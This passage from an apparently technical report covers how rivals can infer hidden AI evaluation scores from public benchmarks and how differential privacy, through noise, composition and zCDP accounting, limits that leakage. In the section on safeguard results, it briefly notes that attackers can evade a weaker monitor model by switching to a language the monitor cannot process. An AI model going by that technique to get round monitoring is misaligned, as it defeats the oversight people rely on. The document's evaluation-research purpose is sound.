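Zeng and Papailiopoulos then hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points on benchmarks mostly scored out of 100. A rival may care more about which model is ahead than about exact scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1 per cent of the time.

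The typical prediction error varied about 40-fold across models. But a rival could tell in advance which predictions to trust, for example by checking whether several methods agree. The 20% of predictions that looked most reliable had a median error of only 1.83 points.

It also matters which scores the rival knows. With five well-chosen benchmarks, among them the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, the median error was 3.93 points, much lower than with five random ones. This figure somewhat understates the error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same table they tested them on and counted the known scores as predictions with no error. Still, an evaluator that reveals a score on a hard reasoning test probably gives away more than one that reveals a score on a niche subject.

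Other researchers have found between one and eight important components. Smola analysed three tables of different kinds. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variance that benchmarks share.

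| Source and data | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smola, subjects of the knowledge test MMLU | 5,452 | 57 | 2 components explain 90% of variance |
| Smola, tasks for text-embedding models | 263 | 56 | 6 components explain 90% |
| Smola, nine leaderboards merged | 118 | 114 | 8 components explain 90% |
| Berriche and colleagues, cybersecurity | 10 | 23 | 1 component explains 95% |
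| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, standard benchmarks | 156 | 10 | 1 factor explains 75% |

The results depend heavily on which benchmarks and models are in the table. MMLU's 57 subjects all belong to one multiple-choice exam, so it isn't surprising that two components nearly cover them. The ten models in the cybersecurity audit ranged from small open models to GPT-5.4, and almost any test will separate models that differ so much. The merged leaderboards are closer to the varied profile a rival would want to fill in, and they needed eight components.

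This doesn't contradict the finding that two factors predict best. A third factor helps only if there are enough scores to estimate its weights, and the public table is mostly empty. Smola says that in another version of the table, too few models have scores in common to estimate the correlations well. A rival with a fuller table could probably use more factors, and large developers may have such a table. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own.

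### Similar models with different profiles

A rival needs at least as many known scores as there are factors to solve for. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and settled on eight factors, which they labelled as skills such as reading long documents and answering specialist questions. Two of the models had almost the same Chatbot Arena rating, 1322 and 1316, but quite different skills.

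Maimon and colleagues used results on 12 tasks to reconstruct the full capability profiles of 20 models they had left out of the analysis. Only one, a small model called bloomz-1b7, had an error large enough for them to flag.

The general factor may also be explaining less of the difference between models' scores than it used to. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group had just four models, so this is a hint at most.

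Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is often a stand-in for a model's size rather than a measure of its ability. The distinction can matter to a rival trying to predict missing scores. Kearns also found that principal components fit the benchmarks they came from too closely, and that a statistical model that treats size separately predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often unfamiliar in this sense, because evaluators keep the questions secret and publish few scores.

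Epoch AI cautions that correlations between benchmarks are inflated when the models span a wide range of release dates, because a 2019 model will lose to a 2025 model on almost anything. Suppose every score is the sum of general capability and an unrelated remainder with half the standard deviation. Two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8. Among leading models, whose general capability might be only half as spread out, the correlation drops to 0.5, and one score explains 25 per cent of the variance in another instead of 64 (own arithmetic). The typical error in predicting one score from another, measured in points, hardly changes. But the leading models, which rivals most want to compare, are so close together that an error of that size can put them in the wrong order.

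Differences in how evaluators run their tests add more error. Berriche and colleagues compared two benchmarks that ask models to rate the severity of software flaws and found that they ranked the same ten models quite differently. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent because the test limited answers to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. It scored 81.4 per cent when the limit was raised. A rival who recovered the first score and used it in the formula would get meaningless estimates for the rest of the profile.

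### Why safeguard results are different

General capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists misuse. The AI Security Institute compared models' GPQA scores with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its robustness by only about 5 per cent (own arithmetic). The institute doesn't say how many models it compared, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

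The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and money a developer puts into them. More capability can even make a model easier to attack. For instance, if a separate, weaker model monitors the conversation, an attacker can switch to a language that the main model can process but the monitor can't.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on AgentHarm, which measures how far a model will go in carrying out harmful tasks. Amazon's Nova-Lite scored 42 per cent on GPQA and Mistral-Large scored 44 per cent, but on AgentHarm's safety scale, where 1 is safest, Nova-Lite scored 0.76 and Mistral-Large 0.24.

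Safety tests don't predict one another very well either. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks, one of them scored in two ways, and on a general knowledge measure. The median correlation was 0.22, and they found no common factor using a standard check, though 18 models are too few to rule one out. Tests of closely related behaviour correlated more strongly: AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though the margin of error was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

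*LPS-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence the other way. It tests whether agents that operate a computer stay safe over long tasks, and more capable models generally did better. It leaves out runs that failed before they could count as safe or unsafe. It makes sense that capability helps more with avoiding accidents on long tasks, which also takes competence, than with refusing harmful requests, which depends more on training and monitoring.

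A rival that recovers E's cyber score can't use it to work out how strong E's safeguards are. But if the rival recovers a safeguard score from an aggregate, it learns something it couldn't have estimated from E's public results, whereas it could already have made a reasonable guess at the cyber score. Safeguard results therefore need at least as much protection as capability results, even though they reveal less about the rest of the profile.

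### What a developer's earlier models give away

An unreleased model has no public scores, but its predecessors usually do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a similar case. They predicted the scores of 27 models released after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and up to GPT-5.1, using only earlier models' scores and a few of each model's own, chosen at random. The median error for a typical model was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

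The ten-score figure looks better than it should, because known scores again count as perfect predictions. Some of these models had little more than 20 scores in total, so nearly half of their "predictions" could have been scores the researchers already knew. The one-score figure is barely affected by this problem, and it matters most if a single score leaks. With an error of nine points, a rival could be fairly sure that E's new model was strong, but couldn't tell whether it was above or below a regulator's limit if the prediction fell close to that limit.

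Knowing whose model it is might make its missing scores easier to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing score. Its median error was 4.70 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 points with them. Some of that improvement may come from scores GPT-5.5 had memorised, and it couldn't have memorised the scores of an unreleased model.

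Some evidence also suggests that a developer's models share a recognisable pattern of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that general capability explained about half the variance in its data. The next component, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that did relatively well on agent tasks and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. A rival that knew an anonymous score came from an Anthropic model could have used this pattern to adjust its guesses, at least for models of that period.

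A developer's own models may be less useful for prediction than similar models from anyone else. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every other model by the same developer from their table and found no clear effect on accuracy, although the effect on one of their two measures fell just short of their threshold. Removing the models with the most similar profiles, whoever made them, clearly made predictions worse. Predictions were also better when the table included recent models. A developer therefore can't protect a new model by publishing nothing about its older ones if a competitor has released a similar one.

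Earlier models are more useful for estimating how much a new one has improved. *Sloth* (2024) found that models from different families can score quite differently even with comparable computing budgets, and used what models in the same family have in common to predict the scores of larger ones. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that, across three developers' model families, a new model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type. Developers also tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models scored highly on it, which gradually removes the old scores a rival would use for comparison.

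Suppose E's previous model scored 0.64 on laboratory planning, and each of E's releases has gained about 0.10. That trend suggests 0.74 for the new model, while the two-factor calculation gave 0.70. If each estimate is typically off by 0.05 and their errors are independent, the average of 0.72 is typically off by about 0.035 (own arithmetic). In practice the errors would be partly correlated, since an unexpected breakthrough would make both estimates too low.

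These methods handle breakthroughs worst. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested a general-purpose program for filling in tables on missing benchmark scores. In one case, the program had only two earlier scores on a task, and a new model's score was 15 standard deviations above the average. The program made large errors on that group of models, though a simpler method's errors were about twice as large. If E's new model had improved that sharply in one area, E's older results would mislead a rival, and only a score from the new model would reveal the improvement.

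Past results are an even worse guide to safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on their handling of situations involving human rights, with separate scores for capability and harm avoidance. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, the capability score rose by 0.71 points while the harm-avoidance score worsened by 0.09. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, capability rose by 0.61 and harm avoidance improved by only 0.11. A rival who expected E's next model to be safer because it was more capable could easily be wrong.

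## How differential privacy limits what an aggregate reveals about one developer

Rivals can draw on public scores, earlier models and one another's results. An evaluator can't know which of these they have, so a useful limit on leakage has to hold whatever they already know. Differential privacy provides such a limit. It requires that the evaluator would be almost as likely to publish the same figure if one developer's results had been different, so no one can learn much about that developer from the figure.

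### The definition

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave the definition that researchers still use, under the name ε-indistinguishability. Let D be the list of all participants' records, and let D′ be the same list with one developer's record changed in any way. Two such lists are neighbours. A record here means everything that the developer contributed, which is a single score in the example of A to E but could be hundreds of scores for several models. Let M be the curator's procedure for turning the data into a published result, including any random noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

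Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probability that the published result falls in S is at most e^ε times what it would be if one developer's record were different. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the probability can't shrink by more than that factor either. The factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. At ε = 0, the published result does not depend on the data.

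The words "every set" rule out schemes that look safe on average. Suppose the curator picks one of the five participants at random and publishes its exact score. E has a one in five chance of exposure, but the result "E scored 0.80" has probability 0.2 if E's score is 0.80 and zero if it is anything else, so no value of ε allows this scheme. Dwork and colleagues use a similar lottery to explain why they didn't choose a more forgiving measure.

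Researchers later relaxed the definition by adding a small allowance, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probability may now exceed the old limit, but by no more than δ. The lottery satisfies this version with ε = 0 and δ = 0.2, so a careless choice of δ can permit what the original definition forbids. In the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) advise setting δ much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of participants.

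### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the published number, which is the most that a change in one participant's record can move it. If scores run from 0 to 1, one developer can move the total of five scores by at most 1, and so the mean by at most 0.2. Sensitivity follows from the calculation, whatever the actual scores are. The noise also depends on ε, which is a policy choice.

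Dwork and colleagues add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at a value y is proportional to e^(−|y|/b). Small errors are the most likely, and each equal step away from zero cuts the density by the same factor. The curator sets b to the sensitivity divided by ε. For the mean of five scores at ε = 1, b is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √2 × 0.2, or about 28 percentage points. This calculation, like the others in this section that use invented scores, is this report's own. Their 2006 paper gives the standard deviation as b, which is too low.

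To prove this, suppose the curator publishes the value t. The density at t is proportional to e^(−|t − m|/b) for a dataset with exact mean m, and to e^(−|t − m′|/b) for a neighbouring dataset with exact mean m′. The distances from t to m and from t to m′ differ by at most |m − m′|, which is at most the sensitivity. The ratio of the densities is therefore at most e^(sensitivity/b), which equals e^ε.

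In the example, A, B, C and D have a total of 2.30. The exact mean would be 0.46 if E had scored 0 and 0.66 if E had scored 1, and no published value is more than 2.72 times as likely in one case as in the other. The protection is stronger when E's possible scores are closer together. If E had scored 0.60, the mean would be 0.58 instead of 0.62, and the ratio between the two likelihoods would be at most 1.22.

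Noise this large defeats the collusion attack. The other four developers can still multiply the published mean by five and subtract 2.30, but the result is now E's score plus five times the noise. That error has a standard deviation of 1.41, while scores range only from 0 to 1. The noise also makes the published mean less accurate for ordinary readers. Half the time the mean is off by more than 0.14, and about one time in ten it is below 0 or above 1.

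With 30 participants, the sensitivity falls to 1/30 and the noise in the mean to 4.7 points. Colluders trying to recover a missing score would have to multiply the mean by 30, which also multiplies the noise, so their error stays at 1.41. A larger group therefore makes the mean more accurate without making any one developer's score easier to recover.

When ε is small, no method of adding noise can make the result for a very small group both private and informative. Any list of five records can be turned into any other by changing at most five records, one at a time, and each change can alter the probability of a given output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, five changes allow a factor of only about 1.65, so readers could hardly tell whether all five models scored 0 or all five scored 1.

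### Clipping scores to a narrower range

The curator can reduce the noise by clipping, which means moving any score outside chosen limits to the nearest limit. With limits of 0.40 and 0.90, one developer can change the mean of five by at most 0.10, and the standard deviation of the noise halves to 14 points. All the example scores lie within those limits, so clipping changes none of them.

Limits of 0.50 and 0.70 would cut the noise further, to 5.7 points. But E's 0.80 would then count as 0.70, and the mean before noise would fall from 0.62 to 0.60. This two-point error is small compared with the noise, but it is always in the same direction, and in a test of dangerous capabilities it comes from understating the most worrying model's score.

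Near and Darais say that analysts must choose the limits without looking at the data. Suppose the curator broke this rule and used the lowest and highest scores, 0.50 and 0.80. Publishing the limits would reveal E's score outright. Even if the limits were kept secret, the size of the noise would depend on E's score. With E at 0.80, b would be 0.06 at ε = 1. Had E scored 0.65, the limits would have been 0.50 and 0.65, b would have been 0.03, and the exact mean would have been 0.59. A published value of 0.80 would be 27 times as likely in the real case as in the alternative, far more than the factor of 2.72 that ε = 1 allows. More extreme values would reveal even more about E's score.

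An evaluator can safely base the limits on the test's own scale or on scores that are already public. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, by Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, describes a more elaborate method that lets the noise depend on the data but ensures that the amount of noise changes only slightly between neighbouring datasets. This method helps most with statistics that one changed record usually barely moves, such as the median of a large group. It helps less with five participants, because changing three scores can move the median anywhere on the scale.

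### Maxima, counts and the name of the top scorer

The maximum always has a sensitivity of 1, however large the group, because one participant can move it from 0 to 1 if everyone else scores 0. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 141 points on a 100-point scale, and clipping scores to between 0.40 and 0.90 only halves it. Near and Darais note that analysts who use differential privacy tend to avoid maxima. These analysts often gauge the scale of the data by estimating quantiles instead, such as the score that 90 per cent of models fall below.

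A count of models above a danger threshold also has a sensitivity of 1, but the count can grow with the size of the group. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 models would matter little for a count of 150 out of 500, but it would make a count of one out of five almost meaningless.

Each developer can also add the noise to its own answer before the answers are combined. In randomized response, each developer reports whether its model passed the threshold, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, an answer has a 73 per cent chance of being true and a 27 per cent chance of being false, so a true answer is about 2.72 times as likely as a false one. A developer whose answer leaks can plausibly say that it was false, and Dwork and colleagues point out that no central server needs to see the true answers.

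Readers can correct for the false answers on average. If r of n developers report a model above the threshold, the estimated true number is (r − 0.27n)/0.46. For example, if the threshold is 0.70, only E is above it. The expected number of reports is then 0.73 + 4 × 0.27 = 1.81, for which the formula gives the true count of 1. The estimate from any single round can be far off, with a standard deviation of 2.1 models, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise added once to the exact count. With 30 developers, the first figure rises to 5.3 because each extra answer adds noise, while the second stays at 1.4.

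A regulator might care more about which developer has the highest score than about the score itself. The curator could add noise to each developer's score and publish only the name of the developer with the highest noisy score. With a suitable noise distribution, the probability of naming a developer is proportional to e^(ε × score), where the score is the one before noise is added. Changing one developer's score by up to 1 then changes the probability of publishing any given name by at most a factor of e^ε. Dwork and colleagues describe a general method of this kind for results that aren't numbers, in which an output's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the right one.

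For the five developers at ε = 1, the curator would name E 24 per cent of the time and A, the lowest scorer, 18 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would name each developer 20 per cent of the time. Naming E half the time would require an ε of about 6.4, at which one developer's score can change the probability of an outcome more than 600-fold. The identity of the top scorer depends heavily on one developer's result, so the curator can't reveal it clearly under a strong privacy guarantee.

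### Gaussian noise and the meaning of delta

Curators can also add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. Each equal step further into the curve's tail reduces the probability density by a larger factor, so the ratio between a published value's densities in the two neighbouring cases grows without limit as the value becomes more extreme. No finite ε can bound that ratio everywhere, so the guarantee needs a δ to cover the extreme values.

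Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single mean. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, its standard deviation has to be about 3.73 times the sensitivity, or 75 points for the five developers, compared with 28 for Laplace noise. It is more useful when the curator publishes many means at once. If one developer can change each of k benchmark means by 0.2, Laplace noise scales with the sum of the changes, 0.2k, while Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.2√k. Gaussian noise can therefore be smaller than Laplace noise for seven or more benchmarks, and for 100 it needs to be only about a quarter as large. With five participants, that would still be far too much noise for readers to learn anything.

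*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ. A natural mistake is to read it as the probability that the limit of e^ε fails. In the Gaussian example, the ratio can exceed 2.72 with a probability of about 0.00016, which is 16 times δ. However, the ratio would usually be only slightly over the limit. If E had scored 1, for instance, the published mean would have to be above 3.3 to exceed it at all. A lottery that publishes a developer's exact score once in 100,000 rounds has the same δ, but its failure is far worse. Near and Darais therefore prefer other relaxed versions of differential privacy, which allow Gaussian noise but exclude such lotteries.

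### How well an observer can detect a high score

An evaluator may find ε easier to judge as a limit on detection. Suppose an observer knows every score except E's and suspects that E scored 0.80 rather than a harmless 0.30. The observer will accuse E if the published result falls in some set S, such as all means above a threshold. Let D be the data if E scored 0.30, and D′ the data if E scored 0.80.

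The probability of wrongly suspecting E is α = Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The probability of rightly detecting the high score is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Since D and D′ are neighbours, the definition immediately gives

probability of detection ≤ e^ε α + δ.

The observer can choose S in any way, with any amount of computing power, and the limit still holds. When ε is large, the right-hand side can exceed 1 and is then no use. But the definition also applies to the results outside S, for which the observer clears E. That gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε × (1 − probability of detection) + δ, which rearranges to

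probability of detection ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α − δ).

The table shows the lower of the two limits when δ is zero.

| ε | 1% wrong suspicion | 5% wrong suspicion | 20% wrong suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 14% | 54% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 37% | 89% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

At ε = 1, an observer who accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly identifying a developer as a high scorer has at most a 14 per cent chance of correctly identifying one. At ε = 5, the guarantee no longer rules out near-certain identification. Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, and experiments have shown that higher values don't always protect people.

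The same limit applies to beliefs: when δ is zero, the published result can multiply the odds a reader gives to E having the high score by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, a customer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of this could raise that estimate to at most 23 per cent.

An observer may detect a high score much less often than these limits allow. With Laplace noise, a score of 0.80 instead of 0.30 moves the mean by 0.10, which is half the sensitivity. An observer who wrongly suspects a high score 5 per cent of the time would detect a real one 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with the limit of 14 per cent.

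With Gaussian noise, stating only ε and δ can make the protection look weaker than it is. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue that a single pair of values can't rule out highly accurate attacks that the actual noise would prevent. They favour reporting Gaussian differential privacy, a single number equal to the largest shift that one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the Gaussian example this is 1/3.73, or 0.27. At a wrong-suspicion rate of 5 per cent, it limits detection to 8.4 per cent, while ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 alone guarantee a limit of only about 14 per cent.

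### Protecting a score, a model or a developer

A value of ε means little until the evaluator defines what counts as one participant's data. This is the unit of protection, which NIST calls the unit of privacy. The participant can be a company as well as a person, because the final version of the NIST guidelines (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes differential privacy as a way of measuring the privacy loss of "entities".

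The draft illustrates the choice of unit with a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought one more or one fewer. It does not necessarily hide whether they bought under 30 or over 200, because those cases differ by many purchases. If the unit is the customer, the guarantee hides both.

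A developer with several models is in the position of that customer. Suppose the evaluator runs four benchmarks and allows each developer up to six models. Developers A, B, C and D enter one model each and E enters six, for 40 scores in total. The evaluator publishes the mean of all 40 with Laplace noise at ε = 1.

| Unit of protection | Most scores in one unit | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of noise | Most that changing E's whole record can multiply a probability by |
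|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 | 0.025 | 3.5 points | 26 billion |
| One model | 4 | 0.10 | 14 points | 403 |
| One developer | 24 | 0.60 | 85 points | 2.7 |

The evaluator could truthfully advertise ε = 1 in every row. But if the unit is one score, changing E's whole record takes 24 steps, each of which can multiply a probability by up to 2.72. The combined limit is too high to give E as a company any real protection. A rival that wants to know whether E is ahead cares about the whole record, and one score often reveals much of the rest.

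An evaluator can protect whole developers with less noise if it limits how much each one contributes. It could accept one model per developer, or average each developer's scores before averaging across developers. Either rule lowers the sensitivity to 0.20 and the noise to 28 points. The second rule also changes what the average measures, because E's six models together would have the same weight as A's one.

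The evaluator also has to know which entries come from the same developer. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that if a system treats each web cookie as a separate person, the people who change their cookies most often get the least protection, although they may care most about privacy. A developer that enters many private versions of a model under different names, as Meta did on LM Arena, would likewise get the least protection if the evaluator protected each model separately.

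The definition so far compares datasets in which one developer's record changes but the developer stays on the list. NIST calls this *bounded differential privacy*, and it lets the curator publish the exact number of participants. A developer that wants to hide having entered an unreleased model at all needs a definition in which neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of its whole record. OpenDP's *The Local Model* gives an equivalent example with a dataset of taxi trips, where protecting a person hides whether they took any trips, while protecting only single trips may still reveal roughly how many they took.

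Some units also cover only a limited time. According to Ted, Apple uses an ε of 16 when it learns new words from what people type on their devices, and the unit is one user's data for one day. If someone types the same word every day for a month, that guarantee doesn't cover the whole month's data. A separate guarantee for each edition of an evaluation report would have the same weakness, because privacy losses add up across releases.

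### What readers can still do and infer

Once the curator has added the noise, no further calculation on the published figure can weaken the guarantee. This property, called post-processing invariance, follows from the words "every set" in the definition. Suppose a rival puts the published figure into a formula and checks whether the answer is above 0.70. The figures that give such an answer form a set, and the definition already limits how much E's record can change the probability of that set.

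The evaluator can therefore round a noisy mean, replace 1.07 with 1, or turn the number into a grade without using any more of the privacy budget. Such changes can still affect accuracy. Near and Darais show that replacing impossible negative counts with zero raises the results on average, and the effect grows as ε falls.

The post-processing guarantee doesn't cover new calculations from the exact data. If the evaluator prints the exact maximum next to a noisy mean, readers still learn E's score of 0.80. The guarantee also doesn't cover an exact standard deviation, error bars calculated from the original scores, or a stolen results file. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, therefore list differential privacy alongside secure computing hardware, physical safeguards and confidentiality agreements as ways to protect an outside evaluation.

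Even when differential privacy works as intended, readers can still learn about E from other sources. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study that links smoking to heart disease. Anyone who knows that a particular person smokes will now think that person is more likely to develop heart disease, but they would have drawn the same conclusion if the person hadn't taken part. Similarly, a noisy average over many developers might show that models trained with a certain amount of computing power can now plan laboratory work. Readers who know how much E used could infer that E's model probably can too. A rival could also predict E's result from its public scores on other benchmarks, which the noise in the aggregate doesn't change.

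The choice of record matters when developers build on one another's work. If B's entry is a modified version of a model that E has released for download, B's score contains information about E's model. The guarantee for E covers only changes to E's own record, with B's score held fixed, so it doesn't limit what readers learn about E's model from B's score.

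## Keeping account of privacy loss across benchmarks and rounds

Noise protects a score less as readers collect more published figures. Suppose the evaluator publishes the mean of the five developers' scores every quarter, with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 1 each time, and no model changes. One published mean has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. A reader who averages eight quarters of means cuts that to 10 points, and averaging 100 quarters would cut it to 3, because averaging k independent errors divides their standard deviation by √k. The four developers who collude against E start with an error of 1.41 in E's score, which is larger than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Their error falls to 0.50 after eight quarters and would fall to 0.14 after 100. These figures, and those for the invented programmes below, are this report's own arithmetic.

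The evaluator could draw the noise once and reprint the same noisy figure until it tests the models again. Reprinting reveals nothing new, but the evaluator has to set the retesting dates in advance. If it drew new noise only when a score had changed, readers could infer from each new figure that some developer's score had changed.

Publishing more benchmarks has a similar effect to publishing more often, because a model that does well in one category tends to do well in others. Noisy means in twelve categories are therefore partly twelve measurements of the same general capability.

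### Adding up the losses

If one developer's record can multiply the probability of each published figure by at most e^ε, it can multiply the probability of two such figures together by at most e^ε × e^ε, or e^(2ε). The exponents add, and so do the small allowances δ. For k releases,

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k and total δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k.

This rule is called basic composition. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy stated the rule only for Laplace noise. *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010), by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, proved it for releases from different databases, with different kinds of noise, where an adversary can use earlier results to choose what comes next. The paper imagines Bob, whose data go into many releases over his lifetime. Someone who sees all the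 results should still be unable to tell whether Bob's data were used in any of them. A developer is in a similar position when several evaluators test it year after year.

A programme that publishes a mean for each of twelve risk categories every quarter for two years makes 96 releases. If each has ε = 0.1, one developer's record can change the probability of any single result by only about 11 per cent. The total ε is 96 × 0.1 = 9.6, which allows that record to change the probability of the 96 results together by a factor of nearly 15,000.

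Privacy losses add up only across releases that include the same developer. If the evaluator published one mean for developers based in Europe and another for those based elsewhere, each developer would lose privacy only through its own group's mean. In the example, though, every developer is in all twelve categories.

### Advanced composition

Basic composition counts every release at its maximum privacy loss. The privacy loss of a published figure is the logarithm of how many times more likely the figure is with E's real record than with some alternative record. At ε = 0.1, the loss always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The noise can make either record look more likely, so the loss is positive for some releases and negative for others, and over many releases the losses partly cancel.

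Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved that the average loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which at ε = 0.1 is about 0.01 per release instead of 0.1. Random variation around that average grows only with the square root of the number of releases. If the evaluator accepts an extra allowance δ′ for the unlikely case of very little cancellation, then k releases with the same ε and δ have

total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

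and a total δ of kδ + δ′. For the 96 releases, with δ = 0 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 5.15 and 1.01, which gives a total ε of about 6.2.

### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

A few years later, *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) gave a simpler and tighter way to track privacy loss. It describes each release by a number ρ (rho) that limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss Z. A release satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy, or ρ-zCDP, if for every α greater than 1 the average value of e^((α−1)Z) is at most e^((α−1)αρ). Roughly, large losses are no more likely than under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so they are possible but very rare.

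A release with privacy parameter ε (and δ = 0) costs at most ρ = ε²/2. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ costs ρ = sensitivity²/(2σ²). The evaluator adds up the values of ρ and can convert the total back at the end, for any δ it likes:

total ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Each release in the example adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the privacy loss, for a total of 0.48 over the programme. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this total converts to ε = 0.48 + 5.15, or about 5.6.

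The table compares the three methods for programmes of different lengths, at ε = 0.1 per release. The last two columns use a total δ of 10⁻⁶.

| Programme | Releases | Basic | Advanced | zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category, two years | 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Twelve categories, one year | 48 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Twelve categories, two years | 96 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Twelve categories, five years | 240 | 24 | 10.7 | 9.3 |

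All three are valid upper limits, so the evaluator can quote the lowest. Simple addition gives the lowest limit for up to 30 releases. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact worst case when every release has the same parameters. For the 96 releases, this is about 4.7. The paper also shows that simple addition can't be improved unless the total δ is allowed to grow. When the parameters differ, computing the exact answer is generally intractable, but a computer can approximate it closely.

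### Gaussian differential privacy

Gaussian differential privacy, the single-number measure that Gomez and colleagues favour, also has a simple rule for combining the privacy loss from several releases. For each release, μ (mu) is the largest shift that one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The total for k releases is √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

If the evaluator used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ten times the sensitivity, each release would have μ = 0.1 and the programme would have μ = 0.98. An observer who studied all 96 results and accepted a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting E would detect a high-scoring E at most 25 per cent of the time. The programme's zCDP total would be 0.48, so the evaluator could also report its privacy loss as ε = 5.6 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A reader given only that pair couldn't rule out a detection rate above 99 per cent.

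*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that many small privacy losses add up to something close to a Gaussian guarantee, whatever kind of noise is used. A long programme that uses Laplace noise could therefore also report an approximate μ.

### Why the programme is useless with five participants

Better accounting doesn't reduce the noise the evaluator has already added to each figure. With five participants, the sensitivity of a mean is 0.2, so at ε = 0.1 the Laplace scale b is 0.2/0.1 = 2, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.8. If the true mean is 0.62, the published figure has only a 22 per cent chance of falling between 0 and 1. Averaging a category's eight quarterly figures would still leave a standard deviation of 1, the full width of the scale.

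Readers would therefore learn almost nothing about any category, and a total ε of 5.6 still isn't a strong guarantee. Lowering the total to 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 10.5 in every release. Publishing less often wouldn't help enough. Two annual means at ε = 0.5 each would bring the total to 1, but the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 57 points. To reduce the noise to 5 points at ε = 0.1 per release, the evaluator would need about 280 participants, and far fewer companies than that build leading models.

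### Several models from one developer

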